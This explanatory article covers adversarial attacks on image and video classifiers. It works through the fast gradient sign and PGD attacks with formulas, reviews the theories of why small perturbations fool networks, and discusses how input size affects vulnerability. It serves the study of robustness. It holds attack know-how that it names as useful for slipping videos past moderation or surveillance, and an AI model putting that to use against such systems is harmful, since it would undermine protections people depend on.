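# Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision and the Added Attack Surface of Video

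## What is an adversarial example, and how does a classifier read a video?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, though a person would judge it unchanged. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda a "gibbon" after each colour value was changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

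Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect in deep image networks and coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method the same year.

Models that classify video have the same weakness. An attacker could get a video past content moderation or make a surveillance system recognise the wrong action, to use two examples from *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), an open-source benchmark that runs attacks against 30 video classifiers. The mathematics is the same for video and still images, but it is easier to learn with still images.

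### Loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute one score per class from an input. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one and outputs the class with the highest probability.

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class, −log p(y | x), where x is the input and y its true label. The loss is 0.01 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.10.

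To train the model, an engineer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This gradient is a list with one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its entry's sign lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value raises the loss, and a larger entry means that the loss rises faster. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who has the weights can find how to change the pixels to raise the loss, using about as much computation as one training step.

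### Budgets, goals and access

The change that an attacker adds to an input x is the perturbation, δ, and the altered input is x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the input, so an L∞ budget of 8 allows the attacker to change every colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. (Many papers rescale colours to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 8/255.) The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels if the changes to the rest are small.

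A budget only roughly approximates human judgement. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within ε. They still defend using these attacks because a model that fails under a small norm-bounded change will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks, though it may still fail elsewhere even if it passes.

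An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the first goal as C(x′) ≠ y and the second as C(x′) = y*, where C is the classifier, x′ is the adversarial example, y is the true class and y* is the attacker's chosen class. The difference matters most when there are many similar classes. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, so Kurakin and colleagues also targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

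Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be a full set of scores or a single label. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defence against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because cryptographers have long assumed that a design will not stay secret.

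Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 videos correctly and an attack causes the model to misclassify 60 of those 80, the attack success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%.

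The choice of measure can change which classifier ranks as more robust. Plinskiy and colleagues report an attack success rate, averaged across their attacks, of 58.4% for a classifier called TSN and 66.0% for the newer VideoMAEv2, so TSN resisted the attacks better on this measure. But VideoMAEv2 had slightly higher robust accuracy (28.6% against 28.2%) because its clean accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 67.8% for TSN.

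### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the weights, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Dropping the gradient's magnitudes makes sense under an L∞ budget because each input value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so even a value with a small effect on the loss should change by the full ε.

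Take an "image" of four grey values, x = (120, 200, 60, 90), and a classifier that tells handwritten 7s from 3s by a weighted sum:

s = 0.05·x₁ − 0.03·x₂ + 0.04·x₃ − 0.02·x₄

A positive s means "7". For this image, s = 6.0 − 6.0 + 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, which the logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts into a probability of 0.65 for "7". Suppose the image is in fact a 7. Raising s then lowers the loss, so the signs of the loss gradient, (−, +, −, +), are opposite to those of the weights. With ε = 8, the attacker gets x′ = (112, 208, 52, 98). The new sum is 5.60 − 6.24 + 2.08 − 1.96 = −0.52, so the probability of "7" drops to 0.37 and the classifier labels the image "3".

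Each of the four values changed by 8, so the perturbation has an L∞ norm (the largest change to any value) of 8 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 8²) = 16. A perturbation of the same size with different signs, (+8, +8, −8, −8), would have left s at 0.6 because its four effects cancel.

For a weighted sum like this one, no other perturbation within the L∞ budget does more damage than the one this method produces. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a full-size classifier of real handwritten 3s and 7s. A budget of a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits legible, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

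Unlike a weighted sum, a deep network has a gradient that changes from place to place, so a single long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and repeated-step attacks on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method cut accuracy by about half even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets did almost no further damage until ε reached 32. Repeating small steps did more damage at any budget below 48, and with finer perturbations.

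Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, is the refined form of that repetition and the attack that the video literature uses most as its yardstick. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The attacker begins at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection, Π, then returns any value more than ε from the original to the edge of the allowed range, and implementations also keep values between 0 and 255. The attacker computes the gradient again at the new point and repeats the process, often for 10 or 20 rounds. A targeted version uses the loss for the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that each round makes that class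 more probable.

In the toy example, with α = 3 and a start at the original image, the first grey value falls from 120 to 117, 114 and then 111, and the projection raises it back to 112. The other three values also stop at their limits. The attack ends where the one-step method did, because the signs of the gradient never change in a weighted sum. In a deep network they do change along the way, so it helps to spend the extra computation on a new gradient at each step.

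To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images from two small-image datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence that PGD is hard to beat, but it does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients fail to reach, so a model that survives PGD may still be vulnerable. PGD remains the standard test for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

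A poorly chosen step size α can make a video model look more robust than it is. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, tried many step sizes against a video classifier and found that only a narrow range gave a strong attack. The best step was about 0.2 × (ε + 1), or 1.8 for a budget of ε = 8. Much smaller steps made the attack very weak.

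### From frames to a label

A classifier reads a colour video as an array of numbers whose four axes are frames, height, width and colour channels. The input dimension is the product of the four axis lengths. A clip of 16 frames, each 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, has 16 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 2,408,448 values, compared with 150,528 for a single frame. The perturbation is an array of the same shape, in effect a very faint second video added to the first. Both attacks apply to video with the same formulas.

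Few classifiers process a whole video at once. An average video in UCF101, a dataset described below, lasts 7.21 seconds at 25 frames per second and 320 × 240 pixels, or about 180 frames and 41 million values. Software therefore samples clips, which are short runs of frames that the model processes together. For instance, a clip made of 16 frames, taken at every fourth position, spans about two and a half seconds. The software shrinks and crops the frames to the model's input size, and the model scores each clip separately. Averaging or a similar step then combines the clip scores into one label for the video.

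Altering a frame that the sampler skips has no effect on the output, so the gradient for that frame is zero. When the model averages scores across clips, the unaltered clips still influence the video's label. For example, if a two-class model gives "diving" probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on three clips, lowering the first to 0.3 changes that clip's label, but the average is still 0.53 and the video keeps its label. Lowering it to 0.1 brings the average to 0.47, which changes the video's label. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that clip length, frame spacing and the rule for combining scores can affect a reported robustness figure as much as the model does, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

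Video models differ mainly in where they combine information across time. The simplest, such as TSN, run an image network on each sampled frame and average the results, so shuffling the sampled frames does not change the output. Recurrent networks also start by running an image network on each frame, but they then process the frames in order and update an internal state at each step, so the order matters. They are an older approach, and the VCR-Bench list of models includes none.

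3D convolutional networks combine information across frames from the first layer. An image network slides small filters across height and width. C3D and I3D also slide them across neighbouring frames, so one filter can respond to an edge moving left. Two-speed networks run two such branches in parallel. In SlowFast, one branch takes few frames and has many channels, which helps it capture appearance. A lighter branch takes many frames to capture motion, and connections between the branches merge the two.

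Video transformers such as TimeSformer and Video Swin cut the clip into small patches and use attention, which weighs each patch against others, including patches from other frames. VideoMAEv2 is also a transformer, which its developers first trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. In all of these designs, a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels of every frame, which is all the attack requires.

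### The datasets

Most attack papers test on one or more of three collections of short videos, each with one human action as its label.

| Dataset | Year | Action classes | Clips | Videos they come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 2011 | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 |
| UCF101 | 2012 | 101 | 13,320 | 2,500 |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 |

The figures come from the comparison in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017). A "clip" here is a whole dataset item of several seconds, longer than the run of frames that a model takes in. HMDB51, introduced in *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011), mixes clips from films and web video. Its current download page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, lists 6,849 clips, slightly more than the original paper. The clips in UCF101, introduced in *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), were cut from YouTube videos,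 often several from the same one, so many are closely related. For example, seven show the same person brushing their hair. Kinetics-400 takes only one clip, of about ten seconds, from each YouTube video, but the dataset has shrunk. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that by October 2020 it had an average of 683 clips per class, or about 273,000 in all, so two papers that both name Kinetics-400 may not have used quite the same videos.

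The datasets also differ in how much recognizing their actions depends on motion. Kuehne and colleagues classified videos using only the coarse scene layout of three frames, and compared the results with those from features that included motion. On UCF50, the forerunner of UCF101, scene layout alone reached 38.8% accuracy and the features with motion reached 47.9%, while guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%. On HMDB51, the figures were 13.4% and 20.2%. Modern networks extract far more than those 2011 features did, but a swimming pool is still a strong hint that someone is swimming. An attack on UCF101 may therefore succeed by corrupting the appearance of single frames, without affecting what the model learned about movement.

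## Why do small changes fool image classifiers?

Researchers have proposed five main causes: the classifier's near-linear behaviour, its use of predictive patterns that people cannot see, ordinary mistakes that happen to lie close to the original image, its reliance on fine detail, and its packing of many concepts into few dimensions. These causes overlap, and none accounts for every attack.

A good explanation should also account for three findings. A perturbation made using one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. A single fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool a model on many images. Adversarial training, in which engineers perturb the training images to fool the model as it learns, makes the model's pixel gradients look more like the objects in the images and less like noise.

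### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed the vulnerability to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. In a linear model, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. The fast gradient sign method changes each input by ε, so a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m changes by ε·m·n. In the four-value example above, the change is 8 × 0.035 × 4 = 1.12, which took the score from 0.6 to −0.52.

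Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the fast-gradient direction, the score of each class followed a nearly straight line, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε, the size of the change. They also attacked a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear design that gives confident answers only near patterns it has stored. This network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%. A maxout network, which is more linear, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%.

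On this view, a perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient, so adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space. That would explain universal perturbations, since the direction matters more than the starting image. It would also explain transfer, if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made against a maxout network to a simple linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of the cases where both erred.

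Linearity alone does not explain adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear classifier on two classes of artificial images, one of which had random noise in the left half and black in the right. The classifier separated the classes perfectly, and the usual attack only turned images into genuine members of the other class. The linear account does not predict which classification problems will lack adversarial examples.

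The linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold exactly, because real networks are not exactly linear near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method for locating every point on a line where a network switches from one linear formula to another. There were such points between images and their adversarial examples, and the fast-gradient direction crossed more of them than a random direction did. The network could still be nearly linear there, because each switch may be slight, and counting the switches does not measure their size.

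### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes the problem to the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. Suppose the average is 0.1 and an attacker can shift f by 0.3 on any image. The feature helps on clean images, but under attack the average falls to −0.2 and the feature tends to indicate the wrong class. Ilyas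 and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

Their main experiment tested whether a model can learn from non-robust features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. They picked a wrong target class for each training image and added a small perturbation that made the classifier choose it.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "frog".
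4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" chose target labels either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for instance, every dog was labelled a "frog". The paper used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

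| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-rule targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence because a model that learned from visible shapes would label every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero. The actual accuracy was 43.7%, which means the perturbations carried information that also identifies unaltered images.

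In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to produce nearly the same internal activations in an adversarially trained model as the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a classifier with some robustness. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary model, the resulting classifier had almost none. The training data therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

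*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that several of the researchers the journal *Distill* invited to respond reproduced parts of the work, and none reported a failed replication. The dispute was over how to interpret the results. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. A linear model restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target set, compared with 10% for guessing. After training on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.8%. Leakage therefore explains some of the random-target result, but Goh found no sign of it in the fixed-rule result.

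Eric Wallace, another respondent, showed that a model can also learn to classify real images from another model's ordinary mistakes. This suggests that the new classifier in the original experiment may be copying the first one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but argued that it copies useful features, since copying useless ones would not make it accurate on real images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not depend on shared features. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A classifier trained on these examples, labelled by a fixed rule, scored 2.5% on real images. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell almost entirely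 black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. The network easily found a robust solution early in training, but then memorised the wrong labels. This made it so fragile that a change about one-ninetieth the size the robust solution could withstand changed its prediction on nearly every test image.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that such "bugs" do exist and that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

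*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the two kinds are. The researchers attacked one CIFAR-10 classifier and counted an attack as a bug if it hardly changed the outputs of four other classifiers, identical to the first except for their random starting weights. By their loosest threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs at ε = 1, 39.6% at ε = 3 and 0.2% at ε = 8. Standard attacks at the usual budget of ε = 8 therefore seem to work almost entirely through patterns that the models share.

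Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, cut the share of bugs at ε = 1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to manipulate shared features stayed at about 3. Adversarial training raised it to about 13.

Two later results weaken the claim that non-robust features are real properties of images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using methods that do not need labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, and compared this with the result of training on the original CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, networks trained on non-robust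 features kept 31% of the original accuracy, while those trained on robust features kept 79%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised classification. Training on the rebuilt "robust" images also protects classifiers less than it first seemed to. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a classifier trained on them had 42.2% robust accuracy at ε = 3 but only 2.0% at ε = 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at ε = 8. Most of the successful attacks at ε = 8 again used shared features, so ordinary training had apparently found new fragile patterns in images meant to contain none.

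### Ordinary mistakes that lie close by

Classifiers also make mistakes on images with random noise, as expected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are the mistakes of this kind closest to the original image.

Their argument starts from a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves an image with n values a distance of about σ√n, but in a random direction, so very little of the movement is towards the boundary. If the classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

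d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 1% becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. A classifier that gets 99 of 100 noisy copies right therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

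Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level at which the classifier misclassified noisy copies 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect from how often these models fail in noise.

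The relationship has exceptions, two of them on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained MNIST model resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise, and its error rate under attack was still 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% when trained without noise.

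Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task where they knew the true boundary between classes. Test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. But when Kindermans and Staats allowed only perturbations that produced images the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. So adversarial examples do not resemble mistakes on clean images, but they may still resemble mistakes on noisy ones, and Ford and colleagues claimed only the second resemblance. The larger gap in the noise account is that it does not explain why networks make mistakes on noisy images.

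### Fine detail and texture

Any image is a sum of low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across it and form broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency patterns, which vary quickly and form texture and grain. Adversarial perturbations usually look like fine noise, which suggests that classifiers rely on high-frequency detail that people ignore.

There is good evidence that image classifiers use fine detail. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learn to classify images from the high-frequency part alone. Ford and colleagues found by accident that an ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on images with heavy noise, but only 10% accurate after JPEG compression, which alters fine detail in ways that people can hardly see. They also noted that training on Stylized ImageNet, in which texture is a poor guide to the class,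 moderately improved accuracy on every type of corruption tested.

But training against small perturbations does not simply make a classifier process images as people do. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and also made the model more vulnerable to fog. Both corruptions mostly affect broad shading, so the training may have replaced one weakness with another. Non-robust cues can also be coarse. In an example from Nakkiran, an attack makes a photograph of a dog slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Reliance on fine detail is therefore probably a description of many non-robust features, not a separate mechanism.

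### Superposition

The newest explanation is based on how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 500 units can represent at most 500 concepts if each has a direction at right angles to all the others. It can represent many more if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because any one image contains few of the concepts, so they seldom interfere with one another.

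When a classifier represents concepts as overlapping directions, an attacker can make them interfere. Suppose the direction for "frog" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 50 unrelated concepts. Raising each of the 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "frog". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they represented more features per dimension, but hesitated to extend the result to real models.

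Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit.

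Superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, could only be measured indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained models more accurately, as one would expect if those models had less superposition. PGD also increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. The one-step attack barely changed that number, even though it also uses the gradient, so not every attack requires a large increase in active features.

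Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built an artificial task in which they could calculate the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions. The PGD attack found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred more often between networks that arranged their features alike. With unrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred, while strongly correlated inputs forced nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

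Stevinson and colleagues then trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes closely predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap between the final class directions therefore explains little about attacks on the network with the ten-dimensional layer, although features may also overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

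*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this account to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones. That frees space and so reduces superposition. The test was easy, though, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and a limited perturbation will overwhelm the weak ones first.

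### How the accounts compare

The table shows how each account would explain the three findings from the start of this section. Some entries follow directly from the account, but none of these studies tested them.

| Account | Transfer between models | Universal perturbations | Clearer gradients after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Models learn similar weights | The direction matters more than the image | Observed in the weights, but not explained |
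| Non-robust features | Models learn the same fragile patterns | A pattern that signals one class could be added to any image | The model stops using patterns that people cannot see |
| Errors in noise | No explanation | No explanation | No explanation |
| Fine detail | Models rely on similar textures | As for non-robust features | The model relies more on visible shapes |
| Superposition | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | In a linear network, the best perturbation depends only on the two classes | Fewer concepts share each unit |

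The strongest evidence for the feature account concerns transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a single ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. They also proved, for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, that adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line between the class centres, which is the difference a person would see.

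Several accounts describe many small effects adding up, whether they come from pixels, weak patterns or overlapping concepts. They also describe much of the weakness as systematic. Averaging several networks would remove a weakness caused by random quirks of individual networks, but when Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve, attacks designed against just one still caused an error rate of 87.9%.

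Researchers disagree mainly over whether fragility is a property of the data or of how a network encodes them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Existing experiments do not settle this. Encoding features in separate dimensions stopped every attack in the artificial task, but that task contained no fragile patterns, so it could not have shown their effect. Rebuilding the training images may also have changed how tightly the network packed its features. Crawford and colleagues' division between bugs and features is ambiguous here too. Networks with different random starts develop similar overlaps, so an attack that exploits those overlaps would transfer between networks and count as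 using a feature of the data.

Researchers cannot yet use any of these accounts to determine how much of an ordinary classifier's vulnerability comes from each cause, or to predict from its design and training data how robust it will be. The accounts also don't explain why human vision ignores patterns that predict the right answer so well. Changing only the amount of superposition in a real network would be one way to separate the causes, but Gorton and Lewis had no means of doing so. Stevinson and colleagues came closer by adding narrow layers, but the narrowest also cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 58.7%, from 89.3% with ten dimensions.

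## Does a larger input make a classifier easier to fool?

A 224 × 224 colour frame has 150,528 values, and a clip of 32 such frames has 4,816,896. From here on, colour values run from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, which is 8 on the 0–255 scale. The largest perturbation of the frame then has an L2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. For the clip it is 68.9, which is √32 ≈ 5.7 times as large, because the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values when each value changes by the same amount.

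The same per-value budget therefore lets an attacker make a much larger total change to a video than to a single image. Whether this makes the classifier easier to fool depends on the model. Attacks on image classifiers usually need smaller changes per pixel as resolution rises, but the theory behind that pattern does not necessarily apply to extra frames, and the pattern does not hold for added frames when a model averages its frames' scores.

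The answer also depends on how the size of the perturbation is limited. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) argue for fixing the change per value. The L2 norms of the perturbation and the image then both grow with the square root of the image's size, so the perturbation stays equally faint relative to the image. If the total L2 norm is fixed instead, an attacker must change each value less on a larger input. The same model can look more fragile as inputs grow when the change per value is fixed, but less fragile when the total norm is fixed.

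### The square-root rule

A small perturbation can raise the loss by roughly the budget times the size of the loss gradient. Under an L∞ budget, this size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A larger input has more entries, so it is easier to attack unless the entries shrink fast enough to compensate.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of d. Engineers give a neuron smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, since its output would otherwise grow out of control. The usual variance is proportional to 1/d, so a typical weight is about 1/√d. If an attacker moves all d inputs by ε in the most harmful direction, the output changes by about

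d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

With ε = 8/255, an adversarial perturbation would change the output by 12.2 for the frame and 68.9 for the clip. Random noise of the same size would change it by only about ε, or 0.03, in both cases, because most of the noise's effects cancel.

The same rule holds for deep networks, whatever the width of their layers. For example, a network might have 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and so block about half of all signals. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. The expected square of one path's contribution to the gradient is therefore (2/100 × 1/2) × (2/50 × 1/2) = 1/5,000. Each input has 50 paths to the output, so the expected square of its gradient is 50/5,000 = 1/100, which depends only on the number of inputs. Adding layers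 doesn't change this result, because each new layer multiplies the number of paths by some factor and divides the expected square of each path's contribution by the same factor.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The weights average zero, have the standard variance and are uncorrelated with one another.
- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights.
- Every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output.

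The theorem's first assumption holds by design before training but fails afterwards. The theorem covers plain stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers. Many current video models fall outside it because they are residual networks, which add shortcuts around layers, or transformers, whose attention weights depend on the input.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore checked whether the rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on size. On test images, the gradients grew with √d as predicted, and vulnerability rose with them. On the training images, the gradients stopped depending on size, even without adversarial training. On test images, stronger adversarial training also weakened this dependence and eventually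 removed it, but by then it had begun to reduce accuracy.

Copied pixels contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability in this experiment came from the networks and their training. Shrinking the images first does not always help. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet with genuine 256-pixel images, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better at full size than on shrunken copies.

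### A model that averages its frames

For a model such as TSN, which averages an image network's scores over T frames, the clip's score is

S = (1/T) × [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(x_T)]

where s(x₁) is the score of the first frame, and so on. The four-value digit classifier from the first section can play the part of the image network. On the 0–255 scale, it gave a "7" a score of 0.6, and the fast gradient sign method lowered that score by 1.12 with ε = 8. Now suppose a video repeats the same four values in every frame. The attacker can lower each frame's score by 1.12, so the average also falls by 1.12, whether there is one frame or 32. The perturbation's L2 norm has grown from 16 to 90.5, but the attacker has gained nothing from the extra length.

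If the perturbation's total L2 norm is fixed at 16, each added frame weakens the attack. The classifier's weights have an L2 norm of 0.0735, so the best perturbation of a single frame lowers its score by 16 × 0.0735 = 1.18, more than the 0.6 needed to turn the "7" into a "3". With four frames, the attacker does best by giving each frame a perturbation of length 8. This lowers every score by only 0.59, so the video keeps its label.

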